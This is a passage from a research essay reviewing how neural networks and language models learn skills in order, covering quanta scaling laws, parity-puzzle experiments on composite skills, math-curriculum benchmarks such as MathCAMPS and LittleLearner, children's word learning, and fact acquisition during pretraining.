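The domino effect also changes the predicted loss curve. If the network learns skills one at a time, the remaining loss after S training steps is proportional to S^−a, which falls faster than the S^−(a/(1+a)) that the quantization model predicts. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. When they trained networks on multitask sparse parity with the best Adam settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions.

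The evidence from language models is mixed. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which measured how loss depends on model size and data, reported exponents of about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Given a size exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the quantization model seems closer. But a later reanalysis of the same results put the data exponent at 0.37, which favours the Domino model.

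In the Pythia models, the quantization model is wrong in the opposite direction. From the size exponent of 0.083, it predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. I would not give this difference much weight, because the measurements come from the four smallest models, which may have been reaching the limit of how many skills they could learn. When they compared exponents from many earlier studies, Michaud and colleagues found the data too messy to support or contradict the quantization model.

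The Chinchilla figures also make the groups of gradients harder to interpret. If a is 0.34, the sizes of the groups should fall as k^−1.34. The measured exponent of −1.24 is closer to this than to the −1.083 that Michaud and colleagues expected, so we can't use the groups to determine which value of a is right.

### Michaud's 2026 version

In the 2023 theory, model size and data limit the number of quanta separately. Michaud and colleagues listed this as a weakness, because in practice developers can make up for less data with a larger model, and the reverse. Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*. According to Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, he kept the power law of use frequencies and made the number of learned skills a function of both size and data. They write the resulting law as

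L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

where L is the loss, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens in the training text, and A and B are constants. With unlimited data, the remaining loss is proportional to N^−a, and with an unlimited model it is proportional to U^−(a/(1+a)). These are the same exponents as in 2023. In between, both limits matter at once, and extra data helps a large model more than a small one.

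Xu and colleagues tested the law on models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. The models went through the same text many times. The Chinchilla law has separate terms for size and data, so it predicts that extra data helps every model equally. In fact the benefit grew with model size, as the quanta law predicts:

| Law | Typical error in the loss | Typical error for the largest amount of text, when fitted to the rest |
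|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 |

SoftQ is a variation on the quanta law with one more constant, which controls how sharply a model goes from being limited by data to being limited by parameters.

This is a success for the theory, but it concerns the total loss, not the order in which models learn skills. Power laws in the loss also have a rival explanation that doesn't involve discrete skills: a network may be fitting a smooth surface more closely as it gets more parameters and data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to unite the two explanations using percolation theory, the physics of how randomly connected points join into clusters. In its model, natural data either form one dominant smooth surface or break up into separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Only data with separate clusters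 would give a network distinct skills to learn in order of frequency.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. If the assumption holds, developers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That would be hard for a skill such as finding a security flaw in a program. Someone would have to decide which of the trillions of training tokens become easier to predict once a model has the skill, and most tokens seem to depend on many skills at once.

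## Must component skills come before the skills built from them?

A component skill usually comes before the skills built from it, because knowing it makes them easier to learn. But a network can sometimes learn a composite skill directly, and it may do so before it learns the component if the training data require the composite much more often. The quantization model allows for neither effect, since it treats all skills as equally difficult and independent of one another.

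The best evidence comes from more parity puzzles, the odd-or-even tasks that Michaud, Liu and colleagues used to test the quantization model. These puzzles are useful because the researchers who build them know exactly which components make up each skill.

### Composites that are hard to learn alone

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on three equally common puzzles about strings of 32 bits. One puzzle used positions 1 and 2, another used positions 3 and 4, and the third, a composite of these two, used all four positions. The network began to learn the composite only when it had perfect accuracy on both of the simpler puzzles.

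The composite puzzle might have come last because four-position puzzles are harder. A control experiment tested this by replacing it with an equally hard puzzle about positions 5 to 8, which was unrelated to the two pairs. The network learned this puzzle much later than it had learned the composite, so it must have used what it learned from the pairs, at least implicitly, to learn the composite.

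A network that starts from scratch has little to guide it, because a partly correct choice of positions doesn't help. There are 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32 and 35,960 ways to choose four. The network doesn't try these sets one by one, but learning still slows exponentially as the number of positions to choose grows.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied a more extreme case. They asked whether developers could build a strong AI for one field by training it only on that field, which might be cheaper and safer than training a general system. Their composite task combined four puzzles, each depending on its own four of 64 random bits, so the task depended on 16 bits in total.

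| Training data | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|
| The composite and its four components | 27 of 40 |
| The composite alone | 0 of 40 |

Each network saw up to 2 billion examples. Composites made up a fifth of the mixed data, and the networks that succeeded on it typically needed about 200 million examples, 40 million of them composites. The networks trained only on composites failed even after seeing 2 billion of them, 50 times as many.

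A network with two hidden layers can work out the four components in one layer and combine them in the next, which turns a 16-position puzzle into a 4-position one. As this explanation predicts, only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite, and those 19 took much longer than networks with two. But they still learned it faster than networks trained on the composite alone, so training on the components must also help in some other way.

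Having the component skills in the training data made it possible for the two-layer networks to learn the composite skill, but 13 of the 40 never learned it.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge doesn't help a model guess the answer. With most language skills, a model that knows half of what it needs can probably often make a better guess than one that knows none of it.

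### Difficulty divided by frequency

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine dependence and frequency in one rule. The time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. They derive it from the way training changes the weights:

1. In each step, the weights move by the learning rate, η, times the average push from all the examples.
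2. Only a share p of the examples need the skill. Assume that the rest, on average, push the weights neither towards it nor away from it.
3. If the examples that need the skill push towards it with average strength s, each step brings the network closer by η·p·s.
4. If the network has a distance d to go, it needs about d / (η·p·s) steps.

The learning rate is the same for every skill, so it doesn't affect the order. The distance d and the strength s both depend on what the network has already learned. Minniti and colleagues combine them as κ = d/s, which they call conditional complexity. The learning time T is then

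T ∝ κ / p

In their example, a network must compute x⁸. Learning this directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to apply squaring three times. Learning to square therefore lowers κ for x⁸ without changing how often x⁸ comes up in the data. If κ were the same for all skills, the rule would reduce to the 1/p of the quantization model.

The derivation assumes that the network is trained with plain gradient descent and that its other skills stay fixed while it learns the new one. Networks trained with Adam tend to learn rare skills sooner, so the rule is a better guide to what speeds up or delays a skill than to exact learning times.

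### A worked example of an inversion

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a component has difficulty 1 and frequency 0.1. The composite has difficulty 4 if the network learns it directly, but only 2 once the network knows the component.

| | Composite frequency 0.11 | Composite frequency 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the component | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Time to learn the composite directly | 4 / 0.11 ≈ 36 | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |
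| Learned first | Component | Composite |

When the composite has frequency 0.11, the network learns the component at time 10, which lowers the composite's difficulty to 2. Even if the network has made no progress on the composite by then, it needs only about 18 more units of time, so it learns the composite at about time 28 instead of 36. When the composite has frequency 0.5, the network learns the composite by time 8, before it learns the component, which is an inversion.

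In general, the composite comes first if

frequency of composite / frequency of component > direct difficulty of composite / difficulty of component

Here the composite has to be more than four times as common as the component. Its reduced difficulty of 2 doesn't affect this threshold, because the reduction applies only after the network has learned the component. If learning the composite directly is nearly impossible, as with the 16-position puzzle, no realistic frequency would produce an inversion.

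In language the direct route may often be easy, as when a model picks up "RUNNING" from all-caps headlines.

For each skill, the calculation counts only the training examples devoted to that skill. If examples of the composite also taught the component, the model would learn the component sooner and inversions would be rarer.

### The hierarchical parity experiments

Minniti and colleagues tested these ideas on a task they call hierarchical sparse parity, which arranges puzzles in trees. The puzzle at the root of a tree uses two positions in a string. Its answer is 1 if they hold an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Every other puzzle has two positions of its own and also depends on the puzzle above it, its parent:

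answer = NAND(parent's answer, parity of its own two positions)

NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and gives 1 in all other cases. Suppose the string is 11010, the parent uses positions 2 and 5, and the composite's own positions are 1 and 3. Positions 2 and 5 hold 1 and 0, so the parent's answer is 1. Positions 1 and 3 also hold 1 and 0, so their parity is 1. Both inputs to NAND are therefore 1, so the composite's answer is 0.

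For each training example, the network receives the whole string, a label for the puzzle, and the correct answer, but not the positions or the shape of the tree. The network can therefore build on the parent's answer or learn the composite directly.

They began with 64 puzzles that had no parents, so that only frequency differed by design. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so the network generally learned common puzzles first. Four repeats, two with new seeds and two with the frequencies reassigned to different puzzles, gave weaker correlations, between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency clearly matters, but some puzzles were easier than others even though all looked equally complex.

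They then trained networks on trees with two levels and varied how often the composites appeared relative to their components. The counts come from three seeds at each ratio:

| Frequency of composite relative to component | Composites learned before their component |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The puzzles were the same in all three settings, so the change in the data must have caused the change in order. Few composites came before the component when they were twice as frequent, but most did when they were five times as frequent. If the difficulty-over-frequency rule holds here, the direct route to most composites was between two and five times as difficult as the component.

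To check whether the networks learned composites directly, Minniti and colleagues tried to reproduce the loss curve in two ways. The first version treated each puzzle as a separate skill, and the second required a composite's component to be learned before the composite. When composites were five times as common, the typical error was 0.070 bits for the first version and 0.136 bits for the second. When they were 1.1 times as common, the two versions gave the same curve.

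This supports the direct route but doesn't prove it, because examples of the composite also contain information about the component. The composite's answer is always 1 when the parent's answer is 0, but only half the time when the parent's answer is 1. A network could therefore learn to compute the parent's parity from the composite's examples, yet fail the parent's puzzle because it hasn't connected that computation with the parent's label. It would then pass the composite's test first, even though it had built the composite from its component.

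Such partial knowledge was useful in a separate run, where each composite combined a single bit of its own with a three-position parity that it shared with other composites. The lowest possible average loss on such a composite is 0.81 bits if the network has learned neither part, 0.5 bits if it has learned one, and zero if it has learned both. On one composite, the network learned the single bit by step 750. The loss on that composite then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. The 16-position puzzle has no such intermediate loss, which probably explains why no network could learn that composite directly.

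Minniti and colleagues also trained a network on a deeper hierarchy of 60 puzzles. Learning time was proportional to p^−0.98, very close to the 1/p in their rule, and each extra level added about 14% to it. They describe this as a mild slowdown from depth rather than a strict requirement to learn the parent first.

The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the two-level experiment. If one extra level adds only 14%, a composite about 1.15 times as common as its component should tend to be learned first. But only 7 of 96 composites were learned first when they were twice as common as their components. Depth and frequency may be hard to separate in the larger hierarchy, especially if the deeper puzzles were also rarer. I trust the two-level experiment more because it changed the relative frequencies and compared each composite with its own component.

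### From parity to number names

None of these results comes from a language model trained on natural text. The closest experiment by Minniti and colleagues used a three-layer transformer that learned to write numbers in English, such as "forty two thousand seventeen" for 42017. It trained on only 300 numbers.

They looked for groups of predictions that improved together during training, on the theory that each group depended on one underlying skill. The groups that improved later tended to be rarer and to involve changes to more of the network. They used the extent of those changes as a rough measure of difficulty. The correlation between frequency divided by difficulty and learning time was between −0.74 and −0.78, depending on how finely they divided the predictions.

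This agrees with the rule, but all the groups come from a single run. The difficulty measure is also weak evidence that one skill depends on another, because it doesn't isolate how much the earlier skill helped with the later one.

In another experiment, they wrote a program that names numbers through 20 small operations, such as reading the tens digit. They trained a second network to follow the program's structure, then trained an ordinary transformer to match that network's intermediate results as well as the correct words. The share of numbers the transformer named correctly rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. On numbers above a thousand that end in a small number, such as 3,045, it rose from 50.5% to 89.9%.

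Teaching the components therefore seems to help models learn the composite skill outside parity puzzles too. But Minniti and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with other seeds or with scrambled intermediate targets, so some of the gain may come from the extra training signal rather than from teaching the right components.

They also say it is unclear whether models learn complex skills as single units. If a model learns to debug programs through hundreds of partial improvements, the difficulty of debugging has no single value.

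In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu, Sun and colleagues examined in real language models, the model did not learn the composite skill before its components. Some of the exceptions may be composites that are common enough on the web for a model to learn directly. To check this, researchers would have to estimate how often predicting the training text requires each composite and each component.

### Theories that put the components first

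Some theories assume that a model can't acquire a skill before its components. For example, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) counts a higher skill as acquired only if the model has learned all its prerequisites. Because such a theory assumes the order, its success in explaining other things is not evidence about the order.

Liu, Liu and colleagues made the same assumption in some of their simulations but relaxed it in others. They multiplied a composite's learning speed by a factor that is meant to stay small until the network has learned the components. In a chain of three skills, the simulated network learned the rarest first and the most common last, because each skill depended on a rarer one. (The exponent they give for this factor, 0.01, seems too small. It would put the factor above 0.9 when each of two components is only 1% learned.)

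When a model could start learning a skill after either of its two components, a skill that depended directly or indirectly on all the others was no longer the last to finish. A composite skill can also be learned before one of its components in this way, because a model with two routes to the composite needs only the components on one of them.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's success rate on a composite skill is the product of its success rates on the component skills. The researchers studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations, including large red circles and large red triangles.

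The model learned the combinations in its training data first. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could produce new combinations that differed from a training combination in one property. It could not produce small blue triangles, which differ in two, until around the 40th pass. This ability appeared suddenly because the model had already learned shape and size but was slow to learn the colour blue.

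If a model gets shape and size each right 90% of the time but colour only 30%, the product of the three rates is about 24%. As colour improves to 90%, the product rises to 73%. A product of success rates can't exceed the lowest of them, so a composite can't reach a pass mark before all its components have reached it. A composite with two equally good components needs about 89% on each to pass at 80%.

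The product rule therefore predicts no inversions if every skill has the same pass mark. It can't describe the 73 parity composites that came before their components, unless the networks knew those components but couldn't answer the component puzzles. The image experiment is also a weak test of the rule, because Okawa and colleagues defined the score for a combination as the product of its three property scores. The order in which the new combinations appeared is more informative.

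They also give a simple model of timing. Suppose a network has a chance p of learning each component in any one step, independently of the others, and never forgets. The chance that it has learned all n components by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, this chance reaches 80% after 161 steps for one component, 224 for two, 290 for four and 358 for eight. Doubling the number of components adds only about 67 steps, so composites come later but not much later. The model leaves out any time needed to learn how to combine the components. This omission is serious because 13 networks never learned the 16-position composite even though their training data included the components.

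On photographs of faces, the order was mostly the same, except that one combination of gender, smile and hair colour that was missing from the training data improved before the combinations that were in it. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of women in the data, so here too an uneven distribution changed the expected order. They warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

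### Combinations of skills in larger models

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) expect composite skills to improve gradually as models grow. In their theory, understanding a text takes several skills drawn at random. A model's competence on one skill is roughly the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is the same share for texts that need both.

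If a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and we join the texts in pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a mistake. If a better model makes mistakes on only 5% of texts, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, so its error rate on pairs is no higher than the first model's error rate on single texts. Arora and Goyal use this to prove that their theory guarantees the same level of performance on pairs of skills for the better model as it does on single skills for the first model.

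If, as scaling laws suggest, a tenfold increase in scale cuts reducible loss by about half, then pairs of skills should reach the level that single skills had before the increase. Groups of four should reach that level after another tenfold increase. These are guaranteed minimums, so real models may combine skills sooner.

In this theory, composite skills generally lag behind their components, but it compares finished models of different sizes and doesn't show when skills emerge during a training run. It also allows exceptions, since combinations of common skills tend to improve sooner than combinations of rare ones.

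The definition of competence makes some exceptions to the component-first order unavoidable. Competence on a skill is an average over texts that also need other skills. A model might work out whom "she" refers to in 80% of all texts, but in 90% of family stories and 60% of court opinions. If the threshold for competence is 85%, the model meets it when the skill is combined with those that family stories need, but not on the skill by itself. To avoid this, researchers have to test the component in a setting that needs as few other skills as possible.

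Arora and Goyal also explain how a model could master combinations of skills it has never seen. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, yet their theory suggests that a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could handle most of them. The networks may have learned the common parity composites directly from examples, but a model can't do this with a combination that never occurs in its training text. It has to build that combination from skills it learned elsewhere, so inversions should be most common among composites that are often needed to predict the training text.

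## Does the order match what people find easy or learn first?

Language models learn mathematical skills in roughly the order schools teach them, with some clear exceptions, but they learn words in a quite different order from children. Even where the orders match, we can't conclude that a model has to learn a skill's prerequisites first. It may learn easy things earlier because people probably write about them more often.

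### School mathematics at training checkpoints

Forty-one US states use a mathematics curriculum called the Common Core. It lists standards for each grade, and each standard describes one skill, such as adding and subtracting within 5 in kindergarten or solving pairs of linear equations in grade 8, when pupils are about 13. Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *MathCAMPS*, turned 44 of these standards into tests for language models. They made the problems in four steps:

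1. A program writes a problem in symbols that fits the standard, and works out the answer.
2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turns the symbols into a word problem.
3. GPT-4 translates the word problem back into symbols without seeing the original.
4. The program solves the new version and discards the problem if the two answers differ.

This produced 4,900 new problems that are unlikely to have been in the models' training text. The 44 standards are about a fifth of the 229 for kindergarten through grade 8. They leave out skills such as explaining a pattern or working with a drawing, so the comparison covers only the order in which schools teach calculations.

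The first version of the paper tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The later version, *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2025), also tested Amber and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Mishra explains in Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) that the prompt included two solved problems to show the answer format.

When Mishra and colleagues grouped the standards by grade, the models learned them largely in school order, with simple arithmetic before algebra. They report that this order "measurably correlates" with the curriculum. They also asked the models follow-up questions, such as the same problem with one number changed. Scores on these rose during training too, which suggests that the models were learning more than the surface form of the problems.

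The scores of finished models give a rough idea of how strong the match is. These are the averages for the models in the first version:

| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

The rank correlation between grade and difficulty in this table is about 0.88. Much of it comes from the contrast between the first four columns, which are almost the same, and the rest. A finished model's scores also show which problems are hard for it, but not when it learned to solve them.

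Grade 6 does not fit the pattern, and Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) noticed one reason when they reused the test in *LittleLearner*. One grade 6 standard covers writing and solving simple equations, but its problems are stories such as one about a farmer who has 414 grapes and sells 78, a subtraction pupils can do in grade 3. Another grade 6 standard, on decimal arithmetic, has the same description in MathCAMPS as a grade 5 one. The test has only four grade 6 standards, so these two could raise the grade's average considerably. Schools often return to a skill to make pupils faster or teach them a new method, but a test that checks only the final answer doesn't measure speed or method.

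### Decimals before fractions

One exception to the school order at the checkpoints was a grade 6 standard on evaluating powers such as 5³. Models also learned to calculate with decimals before fractions, whereas the Common Core introduces fractions first. On the grade 7 standards, all three models learned the decimal skills earlier and improved on them faster, while they learned the fraction skills slowly or not at all.

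Mishra and colleagues think this is because adding decimals looks much like adding whole numbers. The sum 0.28 + 0.45 has the same digits as 28 + 45. To add 7/3 and 2/5, a model has to find the common denominator, 15, convert the fractions to 35/15 and 6/15, and then add them to get 41/15. Multiplying the same fractions takes fewer steps, which may be why some models learned to multiply and divide fractions relatively quickly.

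Another possible reason is that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats decimals more like whole numbers than it treats fractions. Li and colleagues found that giving each digit its own token raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter model, trained on ordinary educational web pages, from 4.6% to 10.3% on problems above grade 5, even though the mathematics was the same. Their experiment didn't compare decimals with fractions.

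Many people find fractions harder than decimals, so the models' learning order may match human difficulty here even though it differs from the school order. The school order reflects a teaching decision and is only a rough guide to what pupils find easy.

A math problem's wording can affect how hard it is for a model more than the arithmetic does. On grade 2 problems, the models did better at adding as many as four two-digit numbers than at word problems with one or two steps and easier sums. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated language of the word problems.

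### A model trained only on elementary-school text

Li and colleagues looked at what happens when the training text stops at grade 5. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and filtered it in four stages:

1. They discarded pages in which more than 5% of the words are ones that people typically learn after the age of 12.
2. They used a language model, Gemini, to label a sample of pages by school level, then trained small classifiers on the labels to sort the rest. Labelling every page with Gemini would have cost about $46 million.
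3. They removed pages with advanced notation, such as exponents, roots and integrals.
4. They removed pages with words that are typical of more advanced text.

For the last stage, they gave each word w a score:

score(w) = log₂(rate of w in advanced text / rate of w in elementary text)

A word that is eight times as common in advanced text scores 3. On one set of labelled passages, the whole filter removed everything above grade 5, but also about 65% of the elementary passages. On another set, of 6,000 passages above its limit, it let through only 3 with clearly advanced concepts.

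Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion parameters, on the resulting 88 billion tokens. They trained a control model of the same size in the same way on unfiltered pages.

On MathCAMPS, LittleLearner did about as well as the control up to grade 5. In higher grades it fell further and further behind, without a sudden drop at any one grade. Harder English can't explain this, because the problems above grade 5 have nearly the same reading level as the others.

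Li and colleagues then tried several ways of improving LittleLearner's mathematics above grade 5:

- **More parameters.** They compared models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger models did much better up to grade 5 and somewhat better in grades 6 and 7, where many problems still resemble elementary arithmetic. In grade 8, all three sizes stayed at the bottom of the scale.
- **More attempts.** With 1,024 attempts at each problem, LittleLearner still solved far fewer grade 8 problems than the control. The main text puts the figure at less than half as many and the appendix at about two-thirds. Both models had almost stopped gaining after about 100 attempts.
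- **Further training.** Fine-tuning on elementary material followed by reinforcement learning brought only modest gains above grade 5. The gains were no larger when the reinforcement learning used problems from all grades.
- **Solved examples.** Three worked solutions in the prompt helped slightly up to grade 5 and not at all above it.

LittleLearner was good at the arithmetic on which grade 8 algebra depends, but none of these methods enabled it to do the algebra. It seems to have needed text that used algebra. This fits the idea that models learn algebra late partly because their training text contains less of it. Li and colleagues removed only the advanced text, though, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model needs arithmetic to learn algebra. Testing that would require removing the arithmetic and keeping the algebra.

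Surprisingly, LittleLearner beat the control on elementary problems at the smallest model size, 0.6 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think that advanced mathematics took up some of the control's limited capacity. Elementary material also made up a larger share of LittleLearner's training text, so it may have done better partly because it saw that material more often.

### Harder division before easier division

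LittleLearner is better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers. Schools teach these in the reverse order, because long division by 24 builds on division by 6. Here is how the model did on three standards that schools teach one after another:

| Grade | What the problems ask for | LittleLearner's results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Multiplication and division within 100 | Good |
| 4 | Quotient and remainder, with a one-digit divisor | Much worse |
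| 5 | Quotient only, with a two-digit divisor | Better again |

The control model didn't learn skills in the order schools teach them either, so the elementary-school text probably isn't what caused the mismatch. Li and colleagues warn against treating LittleLearner as a "digital 12-year-old".

The grade 4 and grade 5 tests differ in more than the size of the divisor, so this may not be a counterexample to the idea that prerequisites come first. A grade 4 problem can require both a quotient and a remainder, as when dividing 4,375 by 6 gives 729 with a remainder of 1. A grade 5 problem requires only a quotient, such as 182 for 4,368 divided by 24. The remainder alone could make the grade 4 problems harder.

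The grade 4 problems may also contain more mistakes. Mishra and colleagues checked 245 problems by hand and found five faulty ones that had passed the automatic check. Three of the five came from the standard on one-digit division. If the sample was drawn evenly from the 44 standards, it included only five or six problems from that standard, so a large share of the problems for that standard may be faulty. A model that answers a faulty problem correctly gets no credit. The sample is too small to estimate the share reliably, but the errors are a good reason to check these problems before building a theory on the scores.

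Even if the difference is real, Li and colleagues tested finished models, so we don't know which kind of division LittleLearner learned first. A model might also learn the harder kind directly, as networks did with common composites in the parity experiments. In multiplication, LittleLearner did better on the grade 4 problems than on the grade 5 ones, which matches the school order.

### Children's words and models' words

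For language, researchers can compare models with records of what children actually learn, rather than with a timetable. Parents go through a list of several hundred words and report which ones their child says. Researchers then fit a curve to the share of children who say a word at each age:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the child's age and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The word's age of acquisition, t₀, is the age at which half of the children say it. According to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021), earlier studies found that a word's frequency, length, part of speech and concreteness of meaning influence its age of acquisition.

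Chang and Bergen were the first to measure ages of acquisition in language models, using more than 600 words from the same list. Models depended far more on word frequency than children do. Concreteness, word length and word type also affected models and children very differently. But both were slower to learn words that tend to occur in longer sentences.

Children hear "the" constantly, but they say words like "ball" and "dog" well before they use "the" regularly. A language model produces "the" almost as soon as training begins. A child can see a ball and ask for it, while a model trained only on text can learn only from the surrounding words.

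Some of the mismatch could come from measuring acquisition differently in children and models. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it. Researchers count a model as having learned a word once its loss on that word falls far enough, which for "the" can happen as soon as the model has learned how common the word is.

*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) therefore tried several other measures on small models, including ones that test whether a model knows where a word can't occur. None produced a correlation between the models' learning and children's, so the mismatch is less likely to be due to one badly chosen measure.

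Children and models also follow different paths in learning determiners, which are words such as "the" and "a" that introduce a noun. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues report this in *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*.

An earlier study of grammar found more agreement between models and people. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and compared them with 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years (*Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?*). The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order and shared some, but not all, of the children's stages.

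The skills these models learned last were already improving in the first steps of training. If a model had to master the early skills before it could begin on the later ones, scores on the later ones should have stayed flat at first. But these first gains may have come from something simpler than grammar, such as word frequencies.

### Why a match with school order proves so little

People tend to learn common words early. The link is close enough that when Li and colleagues built their filter, they used word frequency to estimate the age of acquisition for the roughly 10% of words in their web pages that lacked one. A model that learned words purely in order of frequency would therefore resemble people to some extent in the order it learned them.

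The same is probably true in mathematics. Far more people have a reason to write about adding two numbers than about solving simultaneous equations. Worked solutions add more examples of basic arithmetic, because a web page that solves 3x + 5 = 11 also shows a subtraction and a division. Since prerequisites appear both in their own texts and in texts about the skills that need them, a model that simply learned the most frequent skills first would seem to be working through the prerequisites.

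Statistics can remove part of this effect. Suppose a researcher knows how often the training text needs each skill. The correlation between school order and model order that remains after allowing for frequency is

r(S,M | F) = (r(S,M) − r(S,F) · r(M,F)) / √((1 − r(S,F)²) · (1 − r(M,F)²))

where S is the school order, M is the model's order and F is the order of frequency, with the most common skill first. Suppose the school order and the model's order each have a correlation of 0.8 with frequency. If their correlation with each other is 0.6, the result is −0.11, so frequency explains all of the agreement. If it is 0.8, a correlation of 0.44 remains.

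To use this formula, researchers would have to count how often each skill, rather than each word, appears in the training text. The training texts of Pythia, Amber and OLMo 2 are public, so they could try, but they would need to decide, for example, which pages require a model to divide and which only contain a division sign. If the counts were wrong, some of the effect of frequency would remain in the result and would look like evidence for prerequisites.

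Children don't learn words strictly in order of frequency, so word learning can test whether models follow children's order or frequency. Where the two differ, models mostly follow frequency. I would be cautious about extending this to mathematics, because long division depends on short division far more than learning "dog" depends on knowing "ball". Frequency may still explain some of the exceptions in mathematics. For example, the many prices and measurements on web pages could help models learn decimals before fractions.

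### Separating frequency from prerequisites

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how often a skill appears without changing what it depends on. Suppose researchers train several copies of a model on the same text, except for the examples of division. The examples give only answers, so those with two-digit divisors don't contain any one-digit division. The two explanations then make different predictions:

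| Change to the training text | If only frequency matters | If prerequisites also matter |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit division is more common | The model learns one-digit division first | The model learns one-digit division first |
| Two-digit division is more common | The model learns two-digit division first | One-digit division may still come first |
| An unrelated skill of equal frequency replaces one-digit division | The model learns two-digit division at the usual time | The model learns two-digit division later or never |

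Ordinary training text is like the first row, where both explanations predict the same order. The last row is the most informative because two-digit division is equally common whether or not the text contains its prerequisite. The skill that replaces one-digit division should be about as hard to learn, so that it takes up about as much of the model's capacity.

Researchers have already varied both frequency and prerequisites in parity puzzles, and both mattered. But no school curriculum sets an order for these puzzles, and the experiments didn't measure what people find easy. MathCAMPS and LittleLearner can be compared with a human order, but neither varies frequency and prerequisites separately.

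LittleLearner would be a good starting point for such an experiment because its training text contains so little mathematics above grade 5. Li and colleagues suggest introducing a new topic, such as negative numbers, after the elementary phase and measuring how many examples the model needs to learn it. Researchers could extend this by removing one elementary skill from the training text of one copy and an equally common, unrelated skill from that of another, then teaching both the same new topic. This would test prerequisites more directly than sorting the whole training text by human difficulty, which changes the timing of many skills at once.

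The comparison also needs better data on people. Mishra and colleagues point out that people of different ages could take the MathCAMPS tests, which would show what they find easy rather than when schools teach it. Researchers could also teach people and models an invented system of arithmetic that is new to both, and control how often each group practises each skill.

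## When are rare facts, including hazardous technical ones, learned?

A model usually learns common facts early and rare facts late or never. The effect of frequency is clearer for facts than for arithmetic, because a model can rarely work out a person's birthplace from other things it knows and needs documents that state it. Much hazardous technical knowledge also comes from a small share of the training text, so when a model learns rare facts matters for safety.

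### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked, step by step, how models learn new facts. They took checkpoints of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of the batch with passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the models could not have seen the facts before.

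GPT-4 wrote 120 such passages. The models saw 40 of them ten times each in different wordings, another 40 ten times each word for word, and the last 40 only once. Each passage had 15 test sentences with a missing ending. Five came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several sentences from the passage. The researchers measured the log-probability of the correct ending after every training step.

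The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. It peaked a few steps after each exposure because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over the following steps. The jumps were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined information.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion one, but the gain did not grow during training. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned about as much from one exposure as a checkpoint trained on 170 billion. A model may therefore learn a fact late because it needed more exposures, even if it was capable of learning the fact earlier.

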